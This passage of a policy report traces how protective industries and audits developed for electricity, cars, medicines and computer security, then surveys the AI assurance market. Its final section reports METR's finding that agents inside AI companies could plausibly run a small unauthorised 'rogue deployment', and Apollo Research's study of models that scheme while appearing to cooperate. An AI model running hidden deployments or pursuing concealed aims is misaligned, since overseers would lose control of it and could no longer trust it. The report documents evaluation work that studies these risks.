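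The book's designers expected companies to start at C2 and move up to higher ratings. But Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system in 1990 for lack of customers, and IBM gave its B2 system away to a consulting firm. The government lowered its aim to C2, with the slogan "C2 by '92" and a 1987 policy requiring agencies that handle national security information to use C2 systems. Evaluations peaked at 17 in 1994 and totaled only 76 over 15 years, some of them for new versions of the same product.

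Lipner gives the Orange Book some credit for making individual logins and activity records normal, though he leaves open whether companies would have added them anyway. He thinks it did more harm than good overall, because it diverted researchers and companies into features that customers never used. The NSA's centre tested mainly for a kind of leak that few people outside the armed forces worried about, whereas Merrill's electrical laboratory had tested for fire hazards, which every building owner and insurer feared. Government purchases were also too small to change what companies built.

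In the late 1990s the United States and its allies replaced their national schemes with an international one, the Common Criteria. It kept the detailed examinations but copied a European rule under which the product's maker chooses and pays the laboratory, so makers could look for the most lenient one. A lax laboratory could lose its licence, but *Assurance and Sustainability* states that this never happened. Independent researchers began finding flaws in commercial products at about the same time, and Lipner reports that evaluated products "fared no better under attack" than others. In 2014 the American branch of the scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost.

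### The Morris worm and the first response team

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a program by a Cornell graduate student, Robert Morris, began copying itself across the internet. It got into computers through four weaknesses, including easily guessed passwords. Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security* describes a network so clogged that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, three miles away. The worm infected up to 6,000 computers, according to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors. That was about a tenth of the internet. Experts cleared most sites within two days, and the worm did no permanent damage.

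Two officials at DARPA, the defence research agency that had funded the network, coordinated the repairs by passing fixes between universities. Six days later they proposed a permanent team, and on 14 November the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) opened at Carnegie Mellon University. The agency was able to set it up in 12 days because it needed a budget but no new law. CERT opened ten years before the mass deployment of networked computing. Other countries and companies copied the idea, and by the mid-2010s an international forum had 313 such teams from 68 countries.

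CERT collected reports of flaws, worked with software companies on repairs and sent out warnings. It had no power to make a company fix a flaw or a user install the repair.

### What buyers would pay for

A commercial industry grew up around products that protected their buyers. John McAfee started selling antivirus software in 1987, a year after the first widespread virus for IBM personal computers. In 1992 Digital Equipment sold an early firewall, which filters traffic between a company's network and the internet, and Check Point followed in 1994. Antivirus software mainly looked for code from known viruses, so somebody had to catch and analyse a new virus before the software could stop it.

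The worms of 1999 to 2003 outran both products. CERT's director warned Congress that worms could bypass firewalls, and that while people had days to react to the Code Red worm of 2001, Slammer did significant damage within minutes (Pethia, in *Testimony of Richard D. Pethia*). In most cases a repair, or patch, already existed. Dacey (2003), in *Information Security*, testimony from Congress's auditors, gives these examples:

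| Worm | Released | Patch already available for | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimda | September 2001 | about a month | hundreds of thousands of computers |
| Slammer | January 2003 | six months | over 90 percent of vulnerable computers in ten minutes |
| Blaster | August 2003 | 26 days | over 120,000 computers in 36 hours |

Slammer reportedly shut down an emergency call centre, caused flight cancellations and disabled cash machines. It also infected some of Microsoft's own computers, although Microsoft had written the patch. Incidents reported to CERT rose from just under 10,000 in 1999 to about 82,000 in 2002. CERT estimated that up-to-date patches would prevent about 95 percent of intrusions. Blaster alone caused at least $525 million in damage, according to an estimate given at a 2003 hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives.

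### Anderson's argument about who pays

Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), argued that security fails at least as often because of bad incentives as because of bad technology. Failure is likely when the people who could protect a system are not the ones who lose money when it fails.

His best example is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. In an invented example, a bank's machines suffer £10 million of fraud a year, and spending £3 million on better controls would cut that to £2 million. The controls would save the bank £8 million if it had to refund its customers, but nothing if the customers bore the loss.

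According to Anderson, banks in the three European countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud while spending less on security, because they spent the money where it worked. Four countries are a small sample, and their banks differed in other ways. But greater wealth or caution cannot explain American banks' lower fraud, since they spent less.

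The same reasoning explains the worms. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that a computer user might happily pay $100 for antivirus software to protect themselves, but not even $1 to stop their machine being used to attack Amazon. Software companies also had a commercial reason to rush out insecure products. The first program to win a large market tends to keep it, because users find it costly to switch and other companies write software to work with it. Anderson summarises the resulting policy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Buyers could not easily tell secure software from insecure software, so Akerlof's market for lemons applied too.

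Anderson later wrote that the field of security economics had several origins, but his talk on this paper in December 2001 often gets the credit (Anderson, in *Security Economics*).

### Microsoft changes course

Code Red and Nimda hurt Microsoft as well as its customers. They attacked its web server, and some customers began to reconsider using it, a Microsoft engineer recalls in the company's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022). In January 2002 Bill Gates told all employees that Microsoft's products should become as dependable as electricity, water and the telephone.

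Soon after the memo, in February, the Windows division stopped writing new code for its next server system for a month while its programmers took security training and reviewed existing code (Cherry (2002), in *Security Coding Halt, New Hires*). More than 70 development teams took part, according to a timeline in eWeek, and Microsoft delayed the product. From 2003 it released patches on a fixed monthly schedule. It also changed its compilers, which turn source code into working programs, to add defences against whole classes of attack, so ordinary programmers got protection without becoming security experts.

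Slammer and Blaster still struck after the memo because most customers were running older code. Microsoft later counted 66 vulnerabilities in the first year of Windows Vista, released to consumers in 2007, compared with 119 in the first year of Windows XP. The fall is more impressive because more people were looking for vulnerabilities by 2007. Microsoft did this work without an outside checker or a legal requirement.

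### Laws and contracts that moved the cost

The first important law was the California Legislature's *SB 1386* (2002), which took effect on 1 July 2003. It required businesses and state agencies to tell Californians when an intruder had obtained their unencrypted personal data. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint, which had sold records to criminals posing as legitimate businesses, first notified about 35,000 Californians. It notified another 110,000 or so people elsewhere only after a public outcry. Every state now has a similar law, and since January 2026 an amendment to California's law has given businesses 30 days to notify people (LegiScan, *CA SB446*, 2025).

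The security writer Bruce Schneier argued that breach notification laws make companies face the true cost of a breach (Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*). The measured effect on identity theft has been small. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared states with and without a law and found a reduction of about 6 percent. An earlier version, which covered only 2002 to 2007, found 2 percent. Corporate breaches caused at most 35 percent of known identity thefts, so even a perfect law could not have prevented most of them.

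The laws also vary in whom a company must tell and who can sue. A later study by Aniket Kesari, described in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, argues that researchers should ask which designs work instead of treating all the laws alike. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question of whether the laws work "far from settled". Researchers can no longer easily settle it by comparing American states with and without a law, because every state now has one.

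Card companies wrote the first detailed security rules that ordinary shops had to follow. In December 2004 Visa, Mastercard and three other networks combined their rules into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. It has 12 requirements, such as a firewall, encryption of card numbers sent over public networks, and regular testing. The networks impose the rules on banks, which impose them on shops by contract. Merchants with more than six million transactions a year generally need a yearly assessment, while small ones fill in a questionnaire. A shop can refuse only by giving up card payments, so the standard counts as a binding requirement, introduced six years after mass deployment.

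SOC 2 reports spread through contracts as well. Accountants had used SAS 70, an American auditing standard from 1992, to check the controls of firms that handled other companies' financial records. Technology firms began to wrongly advertise these reports as proof of security. In 2011 the American accountants' institute introduced SOC 2, in which a company chooses and pays an accounting firm to examine its controls over security and, if the company wishes, over availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. No law requires a SOC 2 report, but large customers often refuse to buy software without one, and some AI companies now combine it with an AI certificate.

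### Why cyber insurers did not become the new fire insurers

The American insurer AIG sold one of the first internet liability policies in 1997. By 2024 cyber insurance brought in about $15 billion in premiums worldwide, which is small compared with the losses insurers might have to cover.

Fire insurers in the 1890s could inspect a building, but for years most cyber insurers relied on questionnaires, and a company's defences can change with every software update. Cyber insurers also have fewer past losses to learn from. A worm can strike thousands of insured companies on the same day, whereas one fire rarely burned down thousands of insured buildings in different cities.

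Ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment, caused heavy losses from about 2020. American cyber-insurance prices roughly doubled in 2021, and insurers began to require particular defences, such as multi-factor authentication, which asks for proof of identity beyond a password. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of an electronics manufacturer, International Control Services, after a ransomware attack. The company had said it used multi-factor authentication, but according to Travelers it did so only for its firewall. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. American aviation insurers had faced the same problem a century earlier with pilots who inflated their flying hours.

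### Rules for the products themselves

For most software and connected devices, no general law required security before sale until recently. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024, covers most products that connect to a device or network, from baby monitors to operating systems. From 11 September 2026, makers must report flaws that attackers are already exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027, when makers must also design products securely, ship them without known exploitable flaws and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

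The updates matter because a product that is safe when sold can become unsafe once somebody finds a flaw. Leverett and colleagues warned the European Commission in 2017 that long-lasting goods would need regular patches. Most makers will assess their own products, but makers of firewalls and some other sensitive products will need an outside body to do it.

| Milestone | Year | Years from mass deployment |
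|---|---|---|
| First specialist body: NSA's evaluation centre | 1981 | −17 |
| Common standard for government: Orange Book | 1983 | −15 |
| First emergency response team | 1988 | −10 |
| Binding requirement to disclose breaches: California | 2003 | 5 |
| Common standard and binding contract: card rules | 2004 | 6 |
| Binding requirement for products: EU Act in full | 2027 | 27 |

The last lag starts in 2000, when more than a quarter of households in the 15 countries then in the EU had internet access at home. The other lags start in 1998 in the United States.

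### A large industry

In 2025, the research firm Gartner forecast that the world would spend $213 billion on information security that year and $240 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is roughly 4 percent of the total IT spending Gartner forecast for that year, about $6.08 trillion. That total includes phones, telephone services and the data centres that companies are building for AI, which lowers security's share. Within companies' own IT budgets, the share was about 11 percent in a 2025 survey by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search, slightly down from the year before.

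Laws and contracts create much of the demand for computer security. According to *Assurance and Sustainability*, compliance is still the main driver of security design and investment, and the four largest accounting firms set policy for general business systems while the card industry sets it for payments.

Computer security meets three of the four conditions for maturity, at least among large companies. It lacks measured evidence that harm is falling. Losses reported to the FBI's internet crime centre rose from about $4.2 billion in 2020 to $16.6 billion in 2024. This does not prove that security is getting worse, because the total includes investment scams that firewalls do not stop, and people now do more of their business online. Computer security has no measure that adjusts for use, as deaths per 100 million vehicle miles does for cars.

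Attackers also make security harder to prove than fire safety. Anderson imagined a large program with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing, on average, to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, so the chance that they include the attacker's bug is 1 percent. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, but finding that many would take 100 million hours.) Real bugs are not equally hard to find, and one repair can remove many at once, as Microsoft's compiler defences did. Still, a certificate based on a few weeks of testing cannot show that a determined attacker will fail.

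### What audits and certificates have done for breach rates

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of breach rates between companies with and without SOC 2 reports. Such a study would be difficult because companies usually share the reports only under confidentiality agreements, and companies that buy one probably differ in other ways from those that do not.

The evidence on other schemes is mixed. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal sold by TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. TRUSTe checked applicants lightly, so dishonest sites had the most to gain from buying the seal. Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson studied American hospitals that formally declared they had met federal standards for electronic records, including security. These hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but the improvement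 did not continue the following year.

The British government reports that organisations with the short list of basic defences required by its Cyber Essentials certificate make 92 percent fewer insurance claims. This is the most encouraging figure for any security certificate, but careful organisations are more likely to seek certification, so some of the difference would exist without it.

Card-industry security assessments have the longest record. Assessors certified the American retailer Target in September 2013, about two months before thieves began stealing 40 million card numbers from it. Heartland Payment Systems had also passed an assessment before a huge theft in 2008. Defenders of the rules reply that companies pass once and then let their defences weaken. Verizon, which investigates breaches and assesses card security, reported in 2015 that none of the companies whose breaches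 it had investigated over ten years was fully compliant when breached.

That reply is partly circular, because an investigator who finds how the thieves got in has usually also found a broken rule. Verizon's routine assessments support it better. In 2019 only about 28 percent of organisations still met every requirement when the assessors returned, so lapses were common. Both sides may be right, because a yearly check can test useful things and still miss what happens between visits.

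### Box-ticking and the reply

Critics think many companies buy the certificate instead of the security. Anderson's textbook chapter argues that product evaluations came to protect buyers from liability, particularly in government and banking. A manager who bought a certified product could show that he had done his duty, whether or not the product kept attackers out. Leverett and colleagues describe a worse result in the American electricity industry, where rules imposed security costs on any power station that could restart without help from the grid, and owners could not pass those costs on to customers. Some owners removed the diesel generators that made such a restart possible, which met the rules but left the grid less able to recover from a blackout.

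The defence of compliance is that basic checks deal with common attacks. If CERT was right that patches would stop 95 percent of intrusions, a routine yearly question about patches could prevent more harm than an excellent test of one product. Compliance also helps security staff argue for a budget before anything has gone wrong. This defence is reasonable for companies that would otherwise do nothing, but much weaker for those already doing the basics.

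The clearest measured success came from changing who paid for fraud. From October 2015, the American card networks charged the cost of counterfeit-card fraud in shops to the shop or the card's issuer, whichever had not adopted chip technology. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, so a thief cannot simply copy it as he could a magnetic stripe. By 2019, Visa reported that counterfeit fraud had fallen by more than three-quarters at shops that had upgraded. Thieves moved to online purchases, where the chip gives no protection.

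## Why did some protective industries come early and others late?

The table gives the date of each milestone in the four cases, with the number of years since mass deployment in brackets. Mass deployment came in 1916 for electricity, 1920 for cars, 1881 for medicines and 1998 for networked computing. The dates are for the United States, except for the European Union's law on connected products, whose lag is counted from 2000. The car column covers vehicle design, because rules for drivers came much earlier.

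| Milestone | Electricity | Cars | Medicines | Networked computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First specialist body | 1894 (−22) | 1953 (33) | 1902 (21) | 1981 (−17) |
| Common standard | 1897 (−19) | 1968 (48) | Purity: 1820 (−61); trials: 1970 (89) | Government: 1983 (−15); card payments: 2004 (6) |
| Binding requirement | No single date; insurers' contracts, then local laws | 1966 (46) | Labels: 1906 (25); safety: 1938 (57); efficacy: 1962 (81) | Breach disclosure: 2003 (5); card payments: 2004 (6); products: 2027 (27) |
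| Maturity | Shock: 1980s at the earliest (over 60) | About 1981 (61) | No agreed date | Not yet reached (28 so far) |

The first specialist body arrived between 22 years early and 33 years late. The four lags average about four years, but none is within 17 years of that average, so it would be a poor forecast for a fifth technology. Dated binding requirements came 5 to 81 years late. Common standards came between 61 years early and 89 years late. Medicines account for both extremes, because doctors could agree on what a drug should contain long before they could agree on how to show that it worked.

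Protective industries therefore do not always start late, though they tend to take decades to mature. Electrical testing began 59 years before car-crash research, but measured evidence of falling harm dates from around the 1980s in both cases.

One technology can also have several lags. The American electrical code covered fire 71 years before it required a device to protect against shock, and states began licensing drivers 63 years before Congress regulated car design. A good explanation has to account for these gaps as well as the differences between technologies.

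### Who pays for the harm

Fire insurers paid for the testing that became Underwriters Laboratories because fires cost them money. Most electric shocks did not cost them money, and protection against shocks came decades later. Both dangers came from electricity in the same country, so the comparison is the best evidence in the four cases that it matters who pays for the harm, even if technology explains part of the delay. In computing, the armed forces paid for the Orange Book because their own secrets were at risk, while software companies lost little when a worm infected a customer's machine.

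Software companies also kept a legal protection that makers of physical products had lost. Manufacturers once used contract terms to disclaim responsibility for injuries, but courts rejected those terms in the mid-twentieth century, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. Software is still provided "as is". CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* quotes two legal scholars who knew of no court that had treated a failure to write reasonably secure software as professional negligence.

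But bearing the cost of accidents is not enough to make an insurer work on preventing them. Life insurers lost money whenever a steering column killed one of their customers, yet none built a laboratory like Merrill's for cars. In the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue suggest this is because health, disability and life insurers do not usually know which products their customers own, so they cannot charge more for the dangerous ones. Fire insurers, by contrast, could send someone to look at a building's wiring.

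The people who bear the losses must also be able to act together. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) traces the modern financial audit to a British law of 1844 that required company directors to give investors audited accounts, and workplace safety audits to the demands of trade unions. Investors and union members had organisations to represent them, as fire insurers did. Injured drivers and disappointed patients mostly did not know one another, which made it harder for them to act together.

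This explanation accounts poorly for the timing of laws. Patients bore the losses from bad medicines in 1905, 1937 and 1961, and each time Congress passed a law the next year, although who bore the losses had not changed. Who bears the losses explains private checking much better than public regulation.

### Whether people can see the harm and trace it

The timing seems to have depended more on what people believed had caused the deaths than on how many people died. Officials acted within days in 1937, when doctors could trace a cluster of deaths to one bottle of sulfanilamide. Road deaths were just as visible and far more numerous, but people blamed drivers. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes an industry-sponsored view of car crashes as isolated incidents caused by reckless people. It credits Nader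 with recasting the same deaths as a problem for which carmakers shared responsibility.

Computer break-ins were hard to see because, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, American organisations had no general duty to report most attacks and kept quiet for fear of lawsuits and embarrassment. Early cyber insurance mainly covered breaches of personal data, because state laws forced companies to disclose those, which gave insurers some figures to work with. The legal duty to disclose came before the private market and helped to create it.

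Harm that takes decades to appear is even harder for private checkers to prevent. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses asbestos as an example. People breathed the fibres in the 1950s and 1960s, but the wave of lawsuits came decades later. By then, higher premiums could not change what the companies had done, and some of the companies no longer existed.

Visibility does not explain why computer security began early. The National Security Agency opened its evaluation centre seven years before the Morris worm. Specialists did not need a public disaster to start worrying. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for the state's governor, cites a 1976 academic article that documented 339 computer-related crimes with an average loss of $544,000.

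### Whether a reliable test exists

Merrill's bureau could test an electrical product cheaply, and the result held for every buyer. Medicines were much harder to test before the randomised trial. That difficulty explains a large part of the 81-year wait for proof of efficacy, but almost none of the wait for proof of safety.

Cars also fit this explanation poorly. The physics of stopping distances was already known in 1953, and engineers could have crash-tested cars decades earlier. Regulators needed years to write a test that a court would accept, but they started only after Congress told them to. Demand for a test seems to have come first and led to its development.

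Computing had an early test in the Orange Book, but it was the wrong one for most buyers. Attackers also change their methods, so a pass in one year is weaker evidence of security in the next. Insurers still lack good evidence about which defences work best, partly because, according to Schwarcz and Wolff, the lawyers who oversee investigations sometimes do not want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, in case the record is used in court. The lack of a good test is probably a better explanation of why computer security has not matured than of when it began.

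### Whether a disaster met a prepared proposal

Brundage and colleagues write that many industries accepted rigorous outside checks only after serious incidents. They mention aviation, where standards rose sharply after a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956, thirty years after the industry had asked for its first federal rules.

Among the four cases, the drug law of 1938 fits best, because a reform bill was already before Congress when the elixir killed people. The 1966 Acts fit if a scandal counts as a disaster, since senators could publicize General Motors' treatment of Nader and draw on the Cornell research for safety measures to require. Electricity does not fit, because the insurers' wiring rules came before the public deaths of 1889.

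When the Morris worm spread in 1988, no proposal for new protections was ready. The worm led to a response team in 12 days and, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recounts, to the first conviction under the computer-crime law of 1986, but the weaknesses it exposed remained. The report treats this as a missed chance to secure the internet before it became a commercial network. That may be right, but it is hard to say what a good rule would have required in 1988. The government's main attempt at a security standard was then five years old and already aimed at the wrong customers.

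Nuclear power is a useful check from outside the four cases. A 1975 change in American law required reactor owners to help pay for a major accident at any other owner's plant, so each had a reason to care how the others behaved. Trout observes that they set up no effective body to police one another until after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. They would have had to pay only after an accident, which might never happen, so the cost was easy to ignore.

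Disasters can help explain when a law passed, but they cannot explain a whole lag, because nobody chooses when they happen. Reformers do have some control over how prepared they are when one comes.

### Whether producers organised against it

Car dealers defeated the Cincinnati speed limiter in 1923, and patent-medicine makers put pressure on newspapers. Cigarette companies resisted by keeping people unsure whether smoking caused lung cancer, which did not require proving that cigarettes were safe. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the early 1950s, and the companies' own research confirmed the danger. From 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, and one executive wrote "Doubt is our product". The first American rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on the packet. The companies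 had lobbied for that line and fought a South Dakota bill that would have added a skull and crossbones.

Producers do not always resist. General Electric and Westinghouse helped write the electrical code of 1897, which made it easier to sell the same switch everywhere. Software companies hardly needed to fight a product-safety law, since for decades few policymakers proposed one. Resistance therefore seems to be more a result of who would have to pay under the new rule than a separate cause.

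Support from producers does not prove that a rule is good. The economist George Stigler argued that regulation often serves the firms it covers, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists this among the risks of regulating AI. A company might welcome a costly standard because a smaller rival cannot afford to meet it.

### How the explanations compare

Kroll and colleagues blame incentives and organisation more than ignorance. They argue that in disasters such as the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, people knew about the danger beforehand but did not act on it for social, political and economic reasons. Some people working on the shuttle knew that its rubber seals could fail in the cold. If the same is true of whole industries, better tests alone would not have shortened the lags much.

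However, they studied only failures. People in safe organisations also know about hazards, most of which never kill anyone. Finding out whether known hazards usually go uncorrected would require studying organisations that avoided disaster as well.

None of the five explanations fits all four cases, but two of them together fit every early start. In each, an organised group was bearing the losses and had a practical way to check, as fire insurers, the armed forces and later the card networks did. Where the losses fell on scattered people, or nobody could check cheaply, protection came only with a law. When the law came depended on whether opponents could still blame someone else and whether a scandal or disaster happened when reformers were ready.

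### Can insurers do the regulator's job?

Fire insurers did so well with electricity that some scholars want insurers to do the same elsewhere. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that private insurers can do better than governments at making people careful, because they collect better information and lose money when they get it wrong.

Suppose a factory has a one in fifty chance each year of a £1 million fire, an expected loss of £20,000. Sprinklers would cost £3,000 a year and halve the risk, reducing expected losses by £10,000. If an insurer requires sprinklers and cuts the premium by £6,000, the owner is £3,000 better off, the insurer gains £4,000, and there are fewer fires. An insurer can also charge more to owners without sprinklers, so that those who can fit them cheaply do so, whereas a regulator usually has to require them of everybody or nobody. Insurers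 also share data, inspect sites and pay for research.

The objection to the idea that insurers reduce harm overall starts from moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care because somebody else will pay. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz named that idea the "regulation thesis" and argued in 2022 that its supporters expect too much. In their view, an insurer that makes a customer careful again is mostly undoing carelessness that the insurance caused.

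Research on drivers partly supports both sides. Trout cites one study that found strong evidence of moral hazard among insured drivers, and another in which drivers who accepted monitoring in return for a possible discount became 30 percent safer. Together, they suggest that insurance makes people less careful and that monitoring can restore some of that care, which is close to the sceptics' view. Electrical testing did more, because a labelled switch was safer for whoever bought it, insured or not.

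Factory injuries are a better example of insurers improving safety than road deaths or car safety ratings. Ben-Shahar and Logue write that insurers were rating cars for safety long before the government did, but the government published crash-test results 16 years before the insurers' institute added its own ratings. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, credits insurers with contributing to a 90 percent fall in American road deaths per mile over the twentieth century, but most of that fall came before 1960, when insurers were still paying mainly for driver safety programmes. Trout also cites factory injuries. States made employers liable for them in the 1910s, insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, although machinery also improved in those years.

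Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, offers a way to decide between the two sides. Insurers can improve on a market only where something already makes companies careless. Buyers and competitors put some pressure on a company whose product hurts its own customers, so an insurer has less to correct. Insurers can do the most about rare catastrophes that harm outsiders, especially if the company would go bankrupt before paying for all the damage.

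Nuclear power is the main example. After the Three Mile Island accident, plant owners formed an institute to inspect one another's plants and a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A plant must belong to the institute to buy the mutual's insurance, and inspections affect the premium. Insurers had also estimated the danger more accurately than the government. In the 1970s they expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, while an official report put it at once in 20,000. For a hundred reactors, those rates mean one incident every four years or one every 200 years. Trout writes that the insurers' figure proved roughly right. But a different insurer already covered the industry's liability before Three Mile Island and did not prevent the accident, and federal regulators kept the power to close plants.

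Cyber insurance is the sceptics' strongest example. Schwarcz and Wolff report that most premiums depend on a customer's revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security saves little. Insurers that ask harder questions risk losing customers to those that don't. Trout replies that insurers have begun to scan customers' systems continuously and now agree on some basic defences. Trout also argues that even a crude premium discourages a company from expanding a risky activity. These are fair points, but the scanning and the agreement on defences came more than two decades after the first policies.

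### The Collingridge dilemma

The British academic David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, habits and other technologies depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Britain's Locomotive Act came too early. Parliament wrote it for steam engines, before petrol cars existed. Internet security came too late. The internet's designers built it for a small community of people who trusted one another, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that their choices still make it costly to secure. The report also quotes an international panel of AI experts on an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may prove unnecessary and waiting may leave society unprepared.

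The best argument for some delay is that detailed early rules can freeze first assumptions into law, as *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* warns. If a 1906 law had required proof that medicines worked, it would have had to accept the evidence then available, which was mostly testimonials and doctors' opinions. Waiting also lets regulators learn from others, as British regulators did with seat belts.

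People harmed by a disaster seldom benefit from the protections that follow, and they never agreed to be harmed. American families hurt by a drug disaster in the 1930s had no other country's experience to learn from. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) gives the example of thalidomide, which left more than 10,000 babies with severe physical abnormalities. The United States escaped most of that harm because of the law it had passed after the 1930s disaster.

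People also learn nothing from a delay unless somebody is collecting evidence. For 33 years after cars became common in America, no specialist body systematically studied what injured the people inside them.

Learning by waiting also assumes that society survives its mistakes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of thinking, would allow no second chance, so rules must come before deployment. The conclusion follows if the premise is true, but the histories of electricity, cars, medicines and computers can't test that premise, because society could recover from each of the harms they caused.

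The electrical code came closest to avoiding the dilemma. Its first rules were short, insurers could revise them without a new law, and inspectors could allow exceptions in writing. Requiring accident reports is another modest first step, because the reports supply the missing knowledge and the requirement is easy to repeal. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that American companies could have been reporting cyberattacks for twenty years if the government had not left the job to insurers.

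### What four cases cannot show

Electricity alone refutes the claim that protection always comes late, but four cases are too few to estimate how much each cause matters. Five explanations, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and these cases cover at most four of those combinations. Comparing hazards within one technology helps because the country and the period stay the same, but it adds only a handful of observations.

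The sample also over-represents technologies that survived and checkers that became famous. Most of the dates come from the United States, which has strong courts, large private insurers and a Congress that often acts late, so some of the apparent pattern may be due to American politics rather than technology.

Mökander warns that analogies can carry unexamined assumptions from one field into another, and this applies to the people doing the checking as well as to historians. The four industries borrowed from one another, which makes them weaker evidence than four that developed separately. Merrill's laboratory went on to register aircraft, DeHaven studied plane crashes before car crashes, and the accountants who designed SOC 2 adapted methods from financial audits. Having an example to copy did not guarantee speed, either. Carmakers and their insurers could look to the electrical laboratory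 from the start, but car-crash research still began 59 years after the laboratory did.

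## What does the AI assurance industry consist of, and how large is it?

In 2024 about 524 firms in Britain sold AI assurance, according to the best official count, and they employed about 12,500 people. Only 84 of the firms specialised in it. Far fewer people work at the organisations that test the most capable models for dangerous behaviour. The three best known, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, probably have about 100 staff or fewer between them. Published estimates of the whole market vary from a few hundred million dollars to $276 billion, mostly because they count different things.

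### What the suppliers sell

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, divides AI assurance products into two groups. One is advice, training and procedures that help a company decide what to check and who is responsible for checking it. The other is technical tools that examine the AI systems. Larger suppliers tend to audit a system from design to use and recommend changes, while smaller ones more often audit only how a company governs its AI.

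Some suppliers are young specialists, such as Advai, a British company that does red teaming (attacking a client's AI system to find its weaknesses). Others are large professional firms that have added AI assurance to their services, such as the accounting firm PwC, which has tested AI models for financial companies.

Certification firms mostly work with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, published in December 2023, for managing AI. It covers a company's procedures and does not set a minimum level of performance for its models. If a company sells software that reads hospital scans, the certifier checks whether somebody assesses the risks, keeps records and acts on complaints, but does not measure how often the software misses a tumour.

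UKAS, the UK Accreditation Service, checks the certifiers. In September 2025 it was close to approving seven of them for the AI standard: Alcumus ISOQAR, BSI, Intertek, LRQA, NQA, Schellman and TÜV UK. Another 12 had applications under way. Several of these firms are much older than computing. TÜV UK belongs to a family of German inspection bodies that began by inspecting steam boilers in the nineteenth century.

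Governance software helps a company keep track of its own AI. According to Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), a good platform lists every AI system the company uses, enforces company policy while the systems run, and collects evidence for auditors. Gartner surveyed 360 organisations and found that those with such a platform were 3.4 times more likely to govern AI very effectively. Companies that buy the software probably take more care anyway, so this is weak evidence of the software's effect.

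AI security products protect the buyer from attacks and mistakes. Some block prompt injection, some control which AI services employees may use, and others are gateways between a company's programs and the models they call. These products are closer to antivirus software than to an audit, because they may stop harm but do not usually produce evidence for people outside the company.

### The evaluators of frontier models

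METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It is best known for a chart of the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR pays expert programmers to do a set of tasks, times them, and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. The length of task that agents could reliably complete had been doubling about every seven months, and more recently every three to four, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times profile reprinted in The Star. The profile also quotes a critic who thinks the method is nearly useless. The tasks are limited to programming and AI research, so the chart is a poor guide to other work.

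METR has since moved from testing single models to assessing companies. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation.

Apollo Research, a British group, looks for scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate. It began as a non-profit project and in January 2026 became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose that can take money from investors. Apollo Research (2026) said it could not meet the demand for its work at scale as a non-profit. It now also sells tools that monitor AI coding agents and is looking for its first customers among companies at the frontier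 of building or using agents.

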